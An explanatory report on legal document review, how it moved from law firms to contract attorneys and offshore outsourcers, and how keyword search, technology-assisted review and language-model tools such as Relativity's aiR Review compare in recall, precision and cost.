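# AI document review and the future of legal process outsourcing

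## What is document review, and why is it outsourced?

Document review means reading a large set of documents and labeling each one, for example as relevant to a lawsuit or as confidential legal advice. Lawyers need it in litigation, regulatory investigations and business deals. Law firms traditionally gave the work to their most junior lawyers. Since the early 2000s, firms and their clients have increasingly hired temporary lawyers, as well as companies in India, the Philippines and the cheaper cities of America and Britain, to do it. Legal process outsourcing (LPO) means buying routine legal work from an outside company, often in a country with lower wages. LPO companies are one type of alternative legal service provider (ALSP), a term for any company that sells legal work but is not a traditional law firm.

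Large language models can now do much of the first reading in document review. How badly this hurts outsourcers depends on what they sell, which is more varied than their name suggests.

### One lawsuit, from mailbox to handover

Suppose a customer sues a manufacturer in an American court over a faulty pump. Before trial, each side must give the other the evidence the other requests, a stage called discovery. The customer's lawyers send a list of requests, such as every message about the pump's seal between 2021 and 2023 and every test report. Lawyers call a document responsive if it falls within one of these requests. The documents that might be responsive are mostly emails, chat messages and office files. A large case can have from a million to more than a hundred million of them, according to *Beyond the Bar*, a 2024 paper by Omrani, Yang and colleagues from the review-software company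 Relativity and the consultancy Redgrave Data.

The first step is collection, when the manufacturer's technicians or a vendor find out where the engineers and managers kept their files and copy them. The next is processing, when software removes exact duplicates and converts the files into a form that reviewers can open. Keyword searches and date limits reduce the number of documents further, and often a classifier trained on lawyers' decisions ranks or sorts what remains (the next section explains how).

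Before the reading starts, the senior lawyers on the case write a review protocol. It runs from a few pages to several dozen and sets out the background of the dispute, the people and products involved, and what counts as responsive. First-level reviewers then read every document left after filtering and label it according to the protocol. The reviewers are either junior associates, who are salaried law-firm lawyers in their first few years, or contract attorneys, who are qualified lawyers hired by the hour or the project. They mainly decide whether each document is responsive, but the same reviewer may also have to sort documents by issue, mark especially important ones, and flag health records, trade secrets and possible legal advice. Hard decisions go to the senior lawyers, who sometimes rewrite the protocol halfway through the review as a result.

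More experienced reviewers re-read samples of these decisions. In second-level review, senior contract attorneys or law-firm lawyers then check selected documents, mostly those that the first readers marked responsive or privileged. The law protects a privileged document from disclosure because it contains confidential legal advice or was prepared for litigation. An email in which the manufacturer's head lawyer discusses the leaking seal may be responsive and still be withheld from the other side. Documents that are responsive and not privileged go to the customer's lawyers in a handover called the production. In managed review, an outside provider runs the whole project with its own reviewers, managers and software.

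Review is the most expensive part of producing documents. The research institute RAND's 2012 study *Where the Money Goes* collected cost data on 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically took about 73 cents of every dollar spent on producing documents, processing took 19 and collection took 8. The researchers warned that the eight companies had volunteered and were not a representative sample, and the figures are old. But ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse*, on a pricing survey from winter 2026, still describes review as the most labour-intensive phase and often the most expensive. In the RAND data, law firms were the main recipients of review spending in 45 of the 49 cases with usable figures and vendors were in the other four, so anyone who could review documents more cheaply had a lot of spending to compete for.

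### How good is a review?

Reviewers can miss a responsive document or wrongly flag one that isn't. For example, if 100 documents in a set of 1,000 are responsive, and reviewers flag 150 documents but only 80 of those are responsive, they have missed 20 and wrongly flagged 70.

| | Truly responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 830 | 850 |
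| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Richness is the share of all documents that are responsive, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of responsive documents that the review found, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are responsive, here 80 out of 150, or 53%.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a review when richness is low. These reviewers labelled 910 of the 1,000 documents correctly, but someone who flagged nothing would have labelled 900 correctly with a recall of zero. Lawyers therefore look at recall first. The law does not require perfection and allows cost to be considered, but the producing side is expected to hand over a large proportion of what the other side is entitled to see. Low precision mostly hurts the side doing the review, which pays for unnecessary second readings or gives its opponent documents it could have withheld.

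In a real case, nobody knows the true number of relevant documents. Senior lawyers label a random sample and estimate recall and precision from it, treating their own labels as correct. Those labels can be unreliable. RAND describes an experiment in which seven teams of attorneys, with similar training and identical instructions, judged the same 28,000 documents, grouped into 12,000 families. The strictest team found 23% of the families responsive and the most generous 54%. If the generous team's labels were the answer key, the strict team's recall could not exceed 43%. RAND attributed this kind of disagreement to human error in applying the criteria, rather than to vague documents or requests.

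### Contracts and playbooks

Companies also need this kind of reading outside litigation. A company that signs hundreds of supply and sales contracts a year cannot have a senior lawyer study each one, so its legal department writes a playbook, a list of the terms it will and won't accept. For example, the company might accept any cap on the supplier's liability of twelve months' fees or more, allow six months with a manager's approval, and refuse anything lower. A reviewer checks the other side's draft against the playbook and, where needed, inserts the company's preferred wording or the permitted fallback. Anything the playbook doesn't cover goes to a more senior lawyer. The reviewer produces an edited contract rather than a label, and the same document may come back several times with the other side's edits.

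Due diligence is more like document review in a lawsuit. When one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers check the target's contracts for problems, such as a clause that lets a big customer end its contract if the ownership changes. The lawyers have a fixed set of documents, a list of questions and a deadline. Recall also matters, because a single missed clause can change what the company is worth.

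### How the reading left the law firm

Document review first moved to lower-paid lawyers in the same cities. Above the Law's *The Biggest Wastes Of Money In Document Review*, a commentary on the American trade, recalls junior associates who spent weeks reading dull emails at $300 an hour, and the contract attorneys who took over the work and felt lucky to get a tenth of that. The comparison slightly overstates the saving, because the $300 is what clients paid, while the tenth is what the contract attorneys received.

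According to court records, a staffing agency hired a lawyer named David Lola to review documents for the law firm Skadden at $25 an hour. Courthouse News reported that he worked 45 to 55 hours a week and that his whole job was to check documents for search terms, sort them into categories and sometimes black out text as the protocol required. Working 50 hours a week for 50 weeks would have earned him $62,500, typically without benefits. Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Law Firm Skadden May Be Required to Pay Overtime* (2015) pointed out that junior associates could do the same work on salaries starting at $160,000.

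Lola sued for overtime pay, which American law denies to people who are practising law. In July 2015 a federal appeals court revived his claim. According to a passage quoted in Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work*, both sides had agreed at the hearing that a reviewer whose tasks "could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practising law. The case settled that December for $75,000, shared among Lola and two colleagues.

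Not all review was that mechanical. William Henig, a temporary attorney for the firm Quinn Emanuel, earned $35 an hour and reviewed more than 13,000 documents in two months of 2012, according to Farrell Fritz's *In Parallel Case to Lola v. Skadden Arps*. That is roughly 25 to 40 documents an hour, depending on how long his weeks were. He lost his own overtime claim. National Law Review's *New York Federal Court Says Document Review By Contract Attorney Is Exempt* reports that the judge concluded his work took professional judgment, because he had marked some documents as key and commented on whether others might be privileged. The courts thus treated the work of two people with nearly the same job title quite differently, and a headcount of "document reviewers" doesn't show that difference.

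Overseas providers multiplied from the mid-2000s. The consultancy Prism Legal (2005) began a public list of companies selling outsourced or offshore legal work in April 2005. By February 2008 the list had 111 entries, including a document review service with staff in the Philippines. In India alone, the number of such companies rose from 40 in 2005 to more than 140 at the end of 2009, according to figures from the Indian consulting firm ValueNotes in Bend Bulletin's *Due diligence from overseas* (2010). The Indian companies charged between a tenth and a third of a Western law firm's hourly rate.

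Pangea3 was among the best-known legal outsourcing firms. Two former company lawyers, David Perla and Sanjay Kamlani, founded it in 2004 and opened a Mumbai office with 35 employees the next year. By 2010 one of its managers, a former assistant attorney general of New York state, was running a team of 110 Indian lawyers in Noida, outside Delhi. Thomson Reuters, the information company, bought the business that year, when it had 650 employees at its main centres in Mumbai and New Delhi, according to CIOL's *Thomson Reuters acquires LPO firm Pangea3*. Its first American office under the new owner was in Carrollton, Texas, a suburb of Dallas.

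In 2019 the accounting and consulting firm EY bought Pangea3. EY (2019) said the business had more than 1,100 people and eight centres worldwide, and described its core work as contracts, regulatory compliance and investigations. Less than a year later, EY laid off some of the American staff, about 47 by one insider's count in LawSites' *EY Lays Off Some U.S. Lawyers Who Came Through Pangea3 Acquisition* (2020). Their work had included litigation review. The layoffs came well before language models could process a case file, so job losses in outsourced review are not by themselves evidence that AI is the cause.

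Law firms meanwhile opened low-cost offices of their own. In *Artificial intelligence*, Ziad Mantoura, an executive at Epiq, a large ALSP, describes outsourcing to India and the Philippines first and "on-shoring" afterwards. That sequence is a bit too neat, because the American firm Orrick opened a low-cost centre in Wheeling, West Virginia, in 2002, before Pangea3 existed. Prism Legal's *Are Firms Succeeding with Low Cost Service Centers* says that the centre grew from 70 employees to almost 400, though many of them work in finance, personnel and computing rather than review. In 2011 Law21's *The new capitals of law* listed seven unglamorous cities with such offices or with outsourcing centres, including Dayton, Ohio, which the firm WilmerHale had picked, and Fargo, North Dakota.

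British law firms followed the same pattern. Allen & Overy and Herbert Smith set up in Belfast in 2011, and the journalist Marialuisa Taddia describes later arrivals in Belfast and Birmingham that also wanted lower wages and rents. Freshfields, one of London's most conservative firms, chose Manchester in 2015 and planned for up to 300 support and legal staff there, Legal Business reported.

In their study of these British offices, Carroll and Vaughan (2019) sketch a lawyer who sometimes gets the bulk work that London does not want, such as thousands of certificates of title or routine due diligence. At other times she does the same work as her London colleagues for less pay, and she isn't sure whether clients know that the firm sometimes bills her at London rates. Economists would call this labour arbitrage, which means earning a margin by moving the same work to where wages are lower. Outsourcers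 depend on that margin too, but competition makes them pass more of it on to the client.

### Why this work could travel

Unlike most legal work, document review moved to places like Noida and Fargo, partly because there is so much of it. Omrani and colleagues tested their software on a real lawsuit with about 133,600 documents, a medium number for a large case. At 50 documents an hour, one reader would need about 2,670 hours, or 67 forty-hour weeks. That time would cost about $800,000 at the associates' old billing rate of $300 an hour, or about $67,000 at Lola's wage, before the agency and the law firm add their share. The difference is large enough that a client can pay for managers, secure offices and a second check and still save money.

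The protocol matters just as much. Senior lawyers have to write down what counts as responsive anyway, so someone new to the case can start work after a briefing. The work is also easy to divide. Two hundred people can each take a batch with little need to know what the others are reading, and a client can buy this one step from one company while its law firm keeps the strategy and the court work. In 2012, the companies that RAND interviewed were already choosing vendors for the first pass over documents, a decision they had taken over from their law firms.

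India had particular advantages. *The Evolving Global Supply Chain for Legal Services* (The Practice, 2019), summarizing research by the law professor Vikramaditya Khanna, lists a large supply of English-speaking lawyers, existing experience with this kind of work, and a time zone that lets a project continue overnight in New York. Wages were also low. A reporter for The World (2016) visited the Indian office of UnitedLex, an LPO company based in Kansas, and found a team reviewing hundreds of thousands of documents a month, most of its members between 24 and 28 years old. The company had 750 employees and revenue of $40 million, or about $53,000 per employee, which is a third of what a new associate at a big American firm could earn in salary alone.

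Indian law limited outsourcing by barring the outsourcers' staff from giving legal advice to Western clients, whatever their qualifications. RAND's researchers thought that worries about data security, supervision, privilege and logistics would keep most litigation review from going abroad, and that pay for American contract attorneys was probably already as low as it would go. They also saw little room for faster reading. The boldest claims they found were of about 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, even a trained speed reader gets through a page and a half and understands perhaps half of it. The researchers pointed to software as the next way to save money.

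Software could take on document review the same way outsourcers had, by following written instructions from senior lawyers. Omrani and colleagues took the protocol that the senior lawyers had written for human reviewers and put the relevant parts into their language model's instructions.

### What else the companies sell, and how big the business is

Document review has always been only one part of legal process outsourcing (LPO). When Thomson Reuters bought Pangea3, review was one of its four lines of business, alongside corporate transactions, intellectual property, and risk and compliance. Khanna describes LPO to India as ranging from transcription and light editing to legal research, compliance and the redesign of a client's legal processes. *In A Marriage of Two ALSPs, Repario Acquires UnitedLex* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes a recent deal between two companies with different mixes of services.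 Repario collects and hosts data for litigation, and also does digital forensics and managed review. UnitedLex, which it bought in September 2026, also handles contracts and patents and runs parts of clients' legal departments. Together they have centres in the United States, Mexico, India, Britain and the European Union. A company like Repario before the acquisition depends far more on the price of first-level review than one that mostly manages contracts.

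Because of this mixture, market figures also need careful reading. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Alternative Legal Services Providers 2025* (2025) estimates that ALSPs took in $28.5 billion in 2023, up from between $8 billion and $9 billion in 2015, with growth of 18% a year over the last two years of that period. Its broad definition covers consulting, lawyers and paralegals on loan, the ongoing management of legal functions such as regulatory filings, and services tied to one matter, such as electronic discovery or due diligence, but excludes pure technology companies. Belanger's *ALSP 2025 Report Analysis* notes that about $25 billion of the total belongs to independent ALSPs and the rest to offshoots of law firms and the big accounting firms. The Institute combined several estimation methods to reach its total, and its parent company was itself in the business as the owner of Pangea3 until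 2019.

Narrower counts give much smaller numbers. Sometime before 2010, Columbia Law School's *Is the Future of American Law in India?* cited figures from the consultancy ValueNotes that put the Indian LPO industry at more than 100 companies, 7,500 legal professionals and $146 million a year. Those figures exclude American contract attorneys, law firms' own centres and all operations in Manila. ValueNotes' forecasts also deserve some suspicion, because by the summer of 2010 it had cut its estimate of that year's Indian revenue from $640 million to $440 million.

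Demand for ALSPs in general is well established. In the Institute's survey, 57% of corporate legal departments used one, and cost was the main reason for choosing an independent provider. About half named quality as a barrier, and 44% worried about confidentiality, up from 26% two years earlier. But the revenue figures stop in 2023, the year before Omrani and colleagues published what they call the first test of protocol-driven language models in a live case. The Institute's categories also don't separate document review from other services, so we can't tell how much of the $28.5 billion pays for human review.

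## How does software decide which documents matter?

Suppose that in March 2022 a field engineer at the pump manufacturer sent a colleague this email:

> Bluebird is weeping again in Tulsa, same as last fall. I swapped the ring and it held. I've attached photos and run times. Let's keep this out of the weekly report until Dana has had a look.

Bluebird is the engineers' nickname for the pump, the ring is its seal, and a weeping pump is one that leaks slowly. The customer asked for every message from 2021 to 2023 about the seal, so the email is responsive, even though it doesn't contain the words "pump", "seal" or "leak". Whether a review finds it depends a lot on the method.

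### Keywords and seed sets

Keyword search returns every document that contains certain words. A search for "seal" or "leak" misses the Bluebird email but returns messages about seal-coating the car park and leaks to the press. The lawyers can add "Bluebird" to the search terms, but only if someone has told them about the nickname.

In technology-assisted review (TAR), a classifier learns from lawyers' labels and then ranks or sorts the documents. A simple classifier treats a document as a collection of words or short strings of characters. Each word gets a weight, which is high if the word is common in documents that lawyers labelled responsive and rare in the others. A document's score is roughly the sum of the weights of its words.

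In the older form of TAR, experts train the classifier before the main review. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe the steps in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026). Experts label a seed set, typically a random sample plus some documents they already know to be responsive. They also label a second random sample, the control set, and keep it out of training. The team compares the classifier's predictions for the control set with the experts' labels, and adds training documents until the two agree well enough. Then training ends, the scores become final, and reviewers read from the top of the ranking down to a cut-off.

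If the seed set contains no emails that use the nickname "Bluebird", the classifier can't learn that the word matters. A reviewer may discover the nickname in the third week, but the classifier won't take it into account unless the team reopens the training. A team that keeps consulting the control set to decide whether to train further is in effect tuning the classifier to that set, and needs a fresh sample to measure the final result.

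### Continuous active learning

Continuous active learning (CAL) has no separate training stage. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols* (2014), Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer, compared it with other ways of training a classifier. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), they reduced the starting material to a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document. Law firms often begin with more. *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (McQuillen and McCann, 2026), an overview from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, mentions 500 to 1,000 labelled documents.

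The software trains a classifier on the existing labels and ranks all the unread documents. Reviewers read and label the ones at the top. The software then retrains the classifier with the new labels included and ranks the rest again. Some versions retrain after every decision, others after a batch. The Bluebird email might start halfway down the ranking. Once a reviewer has labelled as responsive a few messages that mention both Bluebird and the seal, the classifier gives the nickname more weight and the email moves up, without anyone having to define the nickname.

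Reviewers stop when so few responsive documents are turning up, say two in the last 500, that further reading isn't worth the cost. They then do an elusion test, reading a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many responsive ones they missed.

The amount of reading depends mostly on how many documents are relevant, rather than on the size of the collection. A patent, *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach*, reports that in a 2015 public evaluation, a basic version of continuous active learning (CAL) consistently found more than 90% of the relevant documents within a reading budget of twice their number plus 1,000. With 5,000 relevant documents, the budget would be 11,000 readings, which is a small fraction of a million-document collection but more than the whole of a 10,000-document one. McQuillen and McCann put the usual reduction in reading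 at a modest 20–40%, and say that the gains shrink a lot once more than 80–90% of the documents are relevant.

CAL's main weakness is that it favors documents similar to those reviewers have already marked relevant. If the finance department discussed the same leaks only as warranty reserves, its emails may share few words with the engineers' and stay at the bottom of the ranking. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend sampling low-ranked documents during the review, and note that well-designed systems mix some random documents into the reviewers' queue. Inconsistent labels also make the ranking less accurate, because the classifier learns from the mistakes.

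### Training on a fixed sample

In a case with 200,000 responsive documents, people using continuous active learning (CAL) still read all or most of them. With S-CAL, Cormack and Grossman's scalable version, people label only a statistical sample. Their 2016 paper, *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, reports that the amount of labelling grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents the software trains on.

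The software first draws a large random sample from the collection. It ranks the sample and gives reviewers a small batch from the top, then retrains and takes a larger batch. Once the batches get big, reviewers label only a random selection from each. If they read 20 documents from a batch of 200 and find eight responsive, the software estimates that the batch contains 80 responsive documents. The process continues until the whole sample has been batched. Each batch is larger than the one before, so doubling the sample adds only a batch or so, and reviewers read a limited number of documents from each.

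A simplified example with a sample of 2,000 documents shows how the software can estimate its own recall and precision:

| Batch, from the top | Documents read | Responsive among those read | Estimated responsive in batch | Recall if the cut-off is here | Precision if the cut-off is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 9% | 90% |
| 80 | 20 | 15 | 60 | 40% | 78% |
| 200 | 20 | 8 | 80 | 82% | 53% |
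| 700 | 20 | 1 | 35 | 100% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |

After people have read 100 documents, the estimated total is 193 responsive documents. A cut-off after the third batch would flag 300 documents, about 158 of them responsive, so recall is 158 out of 193 (about 82%) and precision is 158 out of 300 (about 53%). The lawyers choose a cut-off, such as the one that reaches 80% recall, and the classifier applies the corresponding score to the entire collection.

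A hundred labels are too few for a real case. The single responsive document in the fourth batch stands for 35, so one reviewer's mistake would noticeably shift the estimates. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) used 2,000 labels on about 45,000 documents from American opioid litigation. The estimates also depend on the labels being right. If the reviewers wrongly believe that emails about replacing the ring don't count, S-CAL can report high recall while leaving those emails out. Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL and hold patents on related methods, so they are not neutral about it.

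### From protocol to prompt

In language-model review, as in Omrani and colleagues' test, lawyers describe what they are looking for instead of labelling examples of it. The commercial process since then is easiest to follow in the documentation for Relativity's product, aiR Review. A vendor's manual explains reasonably well what a tool does with a document, but it is poor evidence of how well the tool performs.

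The lawyers first condense the protocol into a prompt. Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria* limits the prompt to 15,000 characters and recommends at most 20 sentences on the case and five to ten on what makes a document relevant. The prompt also includes short lists of people, organisations and unusual terms. Relativity advises against pasting in the other side's requests, which are often too long and complex to give good results. It describes one matter in which 46 requests were sorted by topic into ten prompts, so that the team could see how each topic performed.

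The team then runs the prompt on about 50 documents that people have already labelled, and investigates the disagreements. In the pump case, the first prompt might ask for documents about the performance of the seal in the manufacturer's P-200 pump. The software might rate the Bluebird email as borderline, explaining that it describes an equipment fault but doesn't identify the equipment. The team adds two definitions to its list of terms, "Bluebird" for the P-200 and "ring" for its seal. On the next run, the software scores the email as relevant and quotes "Bluebird is weeping again" and "I swapped the ring" as evidence.

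Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, from the law firm Redgrave, went through this process with documents from a closed regulatory matter. In the first 50, the software classified six documents differently from the original reviewers, and two managers from the original review judged the software right on five of them. The software had also marked eight documents as borderline, all of which turned out to be non-responsive. The team found that the software was giving too much weight to certain industry terms, and rewrote the prompt to explain that these weren't enough on their own. In a second set of 50, the classifications differed on ten documents, and the software was judged right on only four. The team revised the prompt again, this time because of a single keyword. They started the main test after these two rounds, although the second hadn't gone visibly better than the first.

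Before paying for a full run, the lawyers should test the final prompt on a random sample of documents that were not used to write it. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest about 1,000 documents and recommend that whoever writes the prompt not see them. If the results are good enough, the software applies the prompt to every document. According to Relativity's *Creating an aiR Review project*, a job averages 10,000 to 13,000 documents an hour. A person reading 50 documents an hour would need at least 200 hours to review that many.

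Relativity's *aiR for Review* explains that the model receives each document separately and learns nothing from earlier ones. This is an important difference from CAL. Even if the nickname appeared in 10,000 emails, the model would still have no definition of it for the next one. A person has to notice the missing definition and change the prompt.

### Scores, reasons and the cut-off

Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* describes how the software scores each document. A 4 means highly relevant, 3 relevant, 2 borderline, 1 not relevant and 0 highly irrelevant or empty, while −1 marks an error. For scores of 2 to 4, the software also gives a written reason, a counterargument and up to five quotations from the document. It checks each quotation against the document and replaces the score with an error if it can't find one.

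The quotations save time because a reviewer can go straight to the passage that supposedly makes a document responsive. The written reasons deserve less trust. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that they may not reflect how the model arrived at its label, and that a plausible explanation can make reviewers too willing to agree. A model could write a sensible paragraph about the Tulsa leak even if one word determined the email's score.

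The lawyers also have to decide which scores count as responsive. Among the 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files in Keeling and colleagues' main test, the software scored 554 as relevant, none as highly relevant and 368 as borderline. Leaving out the borderline group gave 84% recall and 85% precision. Including it raised recall to 96% but lowered precision to 58%, since only 69 of the 368 were responsive. The five-point scale in effect gave the lawyers two options. Cormack and Grossman make the same complaint about the opioid documents, where they found only two usable cut-offs and "no principled way to choose between them". S-CAL's ranking can be cut anywhere, which helps if a court or an opponent wants a particular level of recall.

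### Who has the final say

A flagged document may still go to a human reviewer. Cormack and Grossman call a review filtered if people read every document that the software flags and hand over only those they also consider responsive. In an unfiltered review, the software's label is final. CAL suits filtered review because people read the top-ranked documents anyway. S-CAL is better suited to unfiltered review. Language-model software works with either, though some lawyers use its scores only to decide what people should read first.

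Suppose software flags 15,000 of 100,000 documents, and people read 50 documents an hour. In filtered review, they would read the flagged documents, which would take 300 hours. In unfiltered review, they would read only the documents used to train and test the software. If there were 2,000 of those, this would take 40 hours. An outsourcer that sells reading by the hour would keep 15% of its old work with filtered review and 2% with unfiltered review.

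Having reviewers filter the software's selections raises precision when they catch its false alarms, and it gives them a chance to notice a trade secret before it is disclosed. But reviewers can also reject responsive documents. In the opioid review, the first-level reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert considered responsive, so no software could have achieved a recall much above two-thirds by the expert's standard after their filtering. Comparing a filtered review by one method with an unfiltered review by another is therefore a poor test of the software, which matters for the accuracy studies in the next section.

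### Where the labels go wrong

Many errors occur because the model lacks information. Relativity's text review uses only the text that software has extracted from a file. The photos attached to the Bluebird email are separate documents with no text, and the model receives the spreadsheet of run times without the message that explains the numbers. A human reviewer opens all three together and sees that they concern the same leak. Relativity's *Revising the prompt criteria* states that if a person marked a document as relevant because of its attachment, the software can't match that decision.

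Keeling and colleagues ran into this with their client's working papers. Each paper's cover page explained what it was, but the cover page was a separate document, and the model never received the two together. The model couldn't use links to supporting files either. It had trouble telling blank templates from completed ones, and it couldn't tell which checklist boxes were ticked, because the ticks weren't in the extracted text. The team gave up on sorting these papers by issue after a small trial. They point out that merging each cover page with its paper might have solved part of the problem. Their model dated from May 2024, which is very old by now, but a newer model still couldn't read ticks that are missing from the extracted text. Relativity's September 2026 documentation still recommends against using its text review for images, videos and spreadsheets with heavy formulas, though a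 separate type of job can now analyse image files.

Dates caused another failure in the same study. The software flagged 93 documents for an issue that covered only 2023, but just 17 belonged there. The model usually had no access to the date, which was stored with the file rather than in the text. Filtering by date before the run would have easily fixed this. Tara Emory reports a similar experience with nine related issues in EDRM's *Case Study*. The software generally did well on questions about what a document discusses, but less well on rules that combined several conditions or depended on dates.

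Short chat messages pose a more basic problem because the software rejects documents with less than about 50 characters of text, such as the reply "yes, swap it tonight". A slightly longer message may be accepted but make no sense without the messages before it. Very long files also cause trouble. The upper limit is 300 kilobytes, and many documents over 150 kilobytes produce errors. Keeling and colleagues' study used tighter limits, which made about 6% of the documents ineligible.

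Some instructions seem clear until a model has to apply them. A protocol might exclude "internal" emails, for instance. Relativity gives the example of a thread whose latest message stays within the company but whose earlier messages include an outsider. ChatGPT treated such a thread as no longer internal, which the writer hadn't expected. Human reviewers might also disagree about it, but one of them would probably ask. A model applies its own interpretation to every such thread, so a vague phrase can produce thousands of identical mistakes, though these are easier to find and correct than a different mistake by each of 50 reviewers.

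Scores also vary a little when lawyers run the same prompt twice. Relativity says they usually move by one level, for example from not relevant to borderline, and that big jumps are rare. But a one-level move across the cut-off decides whether the other side gets the document, and 23% of the documents in Keeling and colleagues' test were borderline. People aren't consistent either. Cormack and Grossman cite a study in which an archivist classified the same documents twice. Of the documents the archivist put in a given category at least once, only 60–81% went into it both times. Ahmadia and colleagues say language models are more consistent than human review teams when set to always choose the most likely answer.

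The software can also fail to return any result for a document. In Keeling and colleagues' test, 26 documents produced no result on the first run, and 16 still had none after two more attempts. Nine of those 16 were responsive, a much higher share than in the whole sample, so a team that treats failed documents as irrelevant will miss evidence.

### Why privilege is harder

The last sentence of the Bluebird email mentions Dana. If Dana is the manufacturer's head lawyer, the engineer may be holding back the report to get legal advice, and part of the email may be privileged. If Dana runs quality control, that part isn't privileged. Even if it was privileged, the protection may be gone if someone later forwarded the email to the company that supplies the rings. A model can recognise from the text that an email discusses a leak, but to judge privilege it needs information that isn't in this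 email's text: who everyone is, whom they work for and who else received the message.

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents in which one of the firm's lawyers used Relativity's privilege tool. The tool needed no prompt, but a lawyer at the firm had to spend close to two weeks of focused work determining whether each law firm, lawyer and third party in the documents was on the client's side, against it or neutral.

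The tool sorted documents into more categories than privileged and not privileged. Some had gone to or from a lawyer but contained no apparent legal advice, some were full of legal jargon but involved no lawyer, and others were unclear. The lawyer found these categories very useful for deciding what people should check, but made little use of the written explanations. The tool favours recall over precision, so it flags many documents that aren't privileged and leaves people to sort them out. This is sensible because an unnecessary check takes a few minutes, whereas handing over a privileged email can reveal the client's legal strategy to the other side.

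Attachments are again a problem. Relativity's *Propagate results to family members* says the tool classifies each document by its own text and doesn't extend the result to attachments or related threads. It suggests that reviewers first check every document the tool predicts to be privileged, then look at the attachments of those they confirm. Privilege review is therefore largely built around people checking the tool's predictions, and they need more legal judgment than first-level responsiveness reviewers.

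### Software that runs several steps

In all the methods above, a person decides what happens next. Agentic systems, which software companies have promoted heavily since 2025, leave more of these decisions to a language model. The model gets a goal, plans steps towards it, carries them out with other software and uses the results of each step to choose the next. In the pump case, an agent might draft a prompt from the customer's requests, run it on a sample, search the engineers' other emails for an explanation of "Bluebird", add the definition and run the prompt again. It could also open the photos and the spreadsheet along with the email.

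Ordinary review products already automate some individual steps. Relativity's product, for example, can draft a first prompt from up to ten case documents, such as the protocol and the complaint. But lawyers still compare the labels, revise the prompt and decide when to run it on the full set of documents, so the product is not an agent in this sense.

An agent that revises its own prompt could repeat the loop hundreds of times, whereas Keeling and colleagues revised theirs twice. More revisions would probably catch more undefined nicknames, but they would also make it easier to end up with a prompt that works perfectly on the test documents and badly on the rest of the collection. The final sample would therefore have to be kept from the agent. It is hard to infer from the Redgrave studies how accurate such a system would be, because both tested software that applies a prompt to one document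 at a time.

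## Are language models as accurate as human reviewers in litigation?

Language models are roughly as accurate as human reviewers at deciding whether a document is responsive. In a large comparison from 2026, a language-model tool found more responsive documents than a team of contract reviewers, but it also produced more false positives. Older kinds of machine learning can do about as well as the language model. Lawyers disagree so often about which documents are responsive that nobody can measure the accuracy of any review exactly.

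### Redgrave's opioid test

In June 2026 Robert Keeling and three co-authors published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a working paper for the law firm Redgrave. They compared two reviews of the same 45,004 documents, which came from the drug maker Mallinckrodt and are now in a public archive on the opioid industry. In one review, a lawyer wrote prompts for Relativity's aiR Review and the software labelled every document. In the other, 24 people read documents in the order chosen by Relativity's older product, which uses active learning.

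The test was deliberately hard. According to Keeling's *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's blog, a document counted as responsive only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Merely mentioning opioids or sales was not enough.

An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the software's labels and found 73 of them responsive. Taking the expert's labels as correct, Cormack and Grossman give the tool's recall as 87.7% and its precision as 28.6%, against 64.4% and 39.2% for the team. Those percentages correspond to roughly the following counts:

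| In the sample of 1,000 | Language-model tool | 24-person team |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive documents found | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Documents wrongly flagged | 160 | 73 |
| Total flagged | 224 | 120 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 29% (23–35%) | 39% (30–48%) |

With only 73 responsive documents in the sample, the estimates are rough. But the two ranges for recall don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in precision is less certain.

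Across the whole collection, these rates mean that the tool flagged about 10,000 documents and the team about 5,400. With the tool, the client would get roughly 770 more responsive documents, but would have to check or hand over about 3,900 more that weren't responsive. Keeling argues that this is often a good trade in high-stakes matters, where missing an important document is the greater risk. The 88% also depends on a generous cut-off that counts documents the tool rated as marginal and those on which it returned an error.

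The companies involved had an interest in the study's result. Relativity, whose product did well, advertises the study in *Putting Gen AI to the Test* and calls it independent. The review company Cimplifi hosted the documents and ran the human review. In *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), Cimplifi describes itself as a neutral participant and says that its reviewers didn't know they were part of a study. This strengthens the study because the reviewers had no reason to work differently from usual.

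Cimplifi itself was hardly neutral, though. It had joined Relativity's early-access programme for the same tool, and its marketing says it "championed" generative AI for its clients. Doug Austin, who runs the trade blog eDiscovery Today, reported in October 2025 that Cimplifi was the first company to offer unlimited use of the tool at an all-in price. It therefore sold both human review and the software that outperformed the human reviewers in the study. Keeling, Relativity and Cimplifi don't say in their announcements who paid for the study.

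### Why the team's own check found nothing missing

The managed review's elusion test turned up no responsive documents, so the software reported 100% recall. The expert's sample put the figure at 64%.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes a Redgrave passage that explains this gap in elusion testing. The elusion sample comes only from documents that the software never showed to a reviewer, so it can't include a responsive document that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected.

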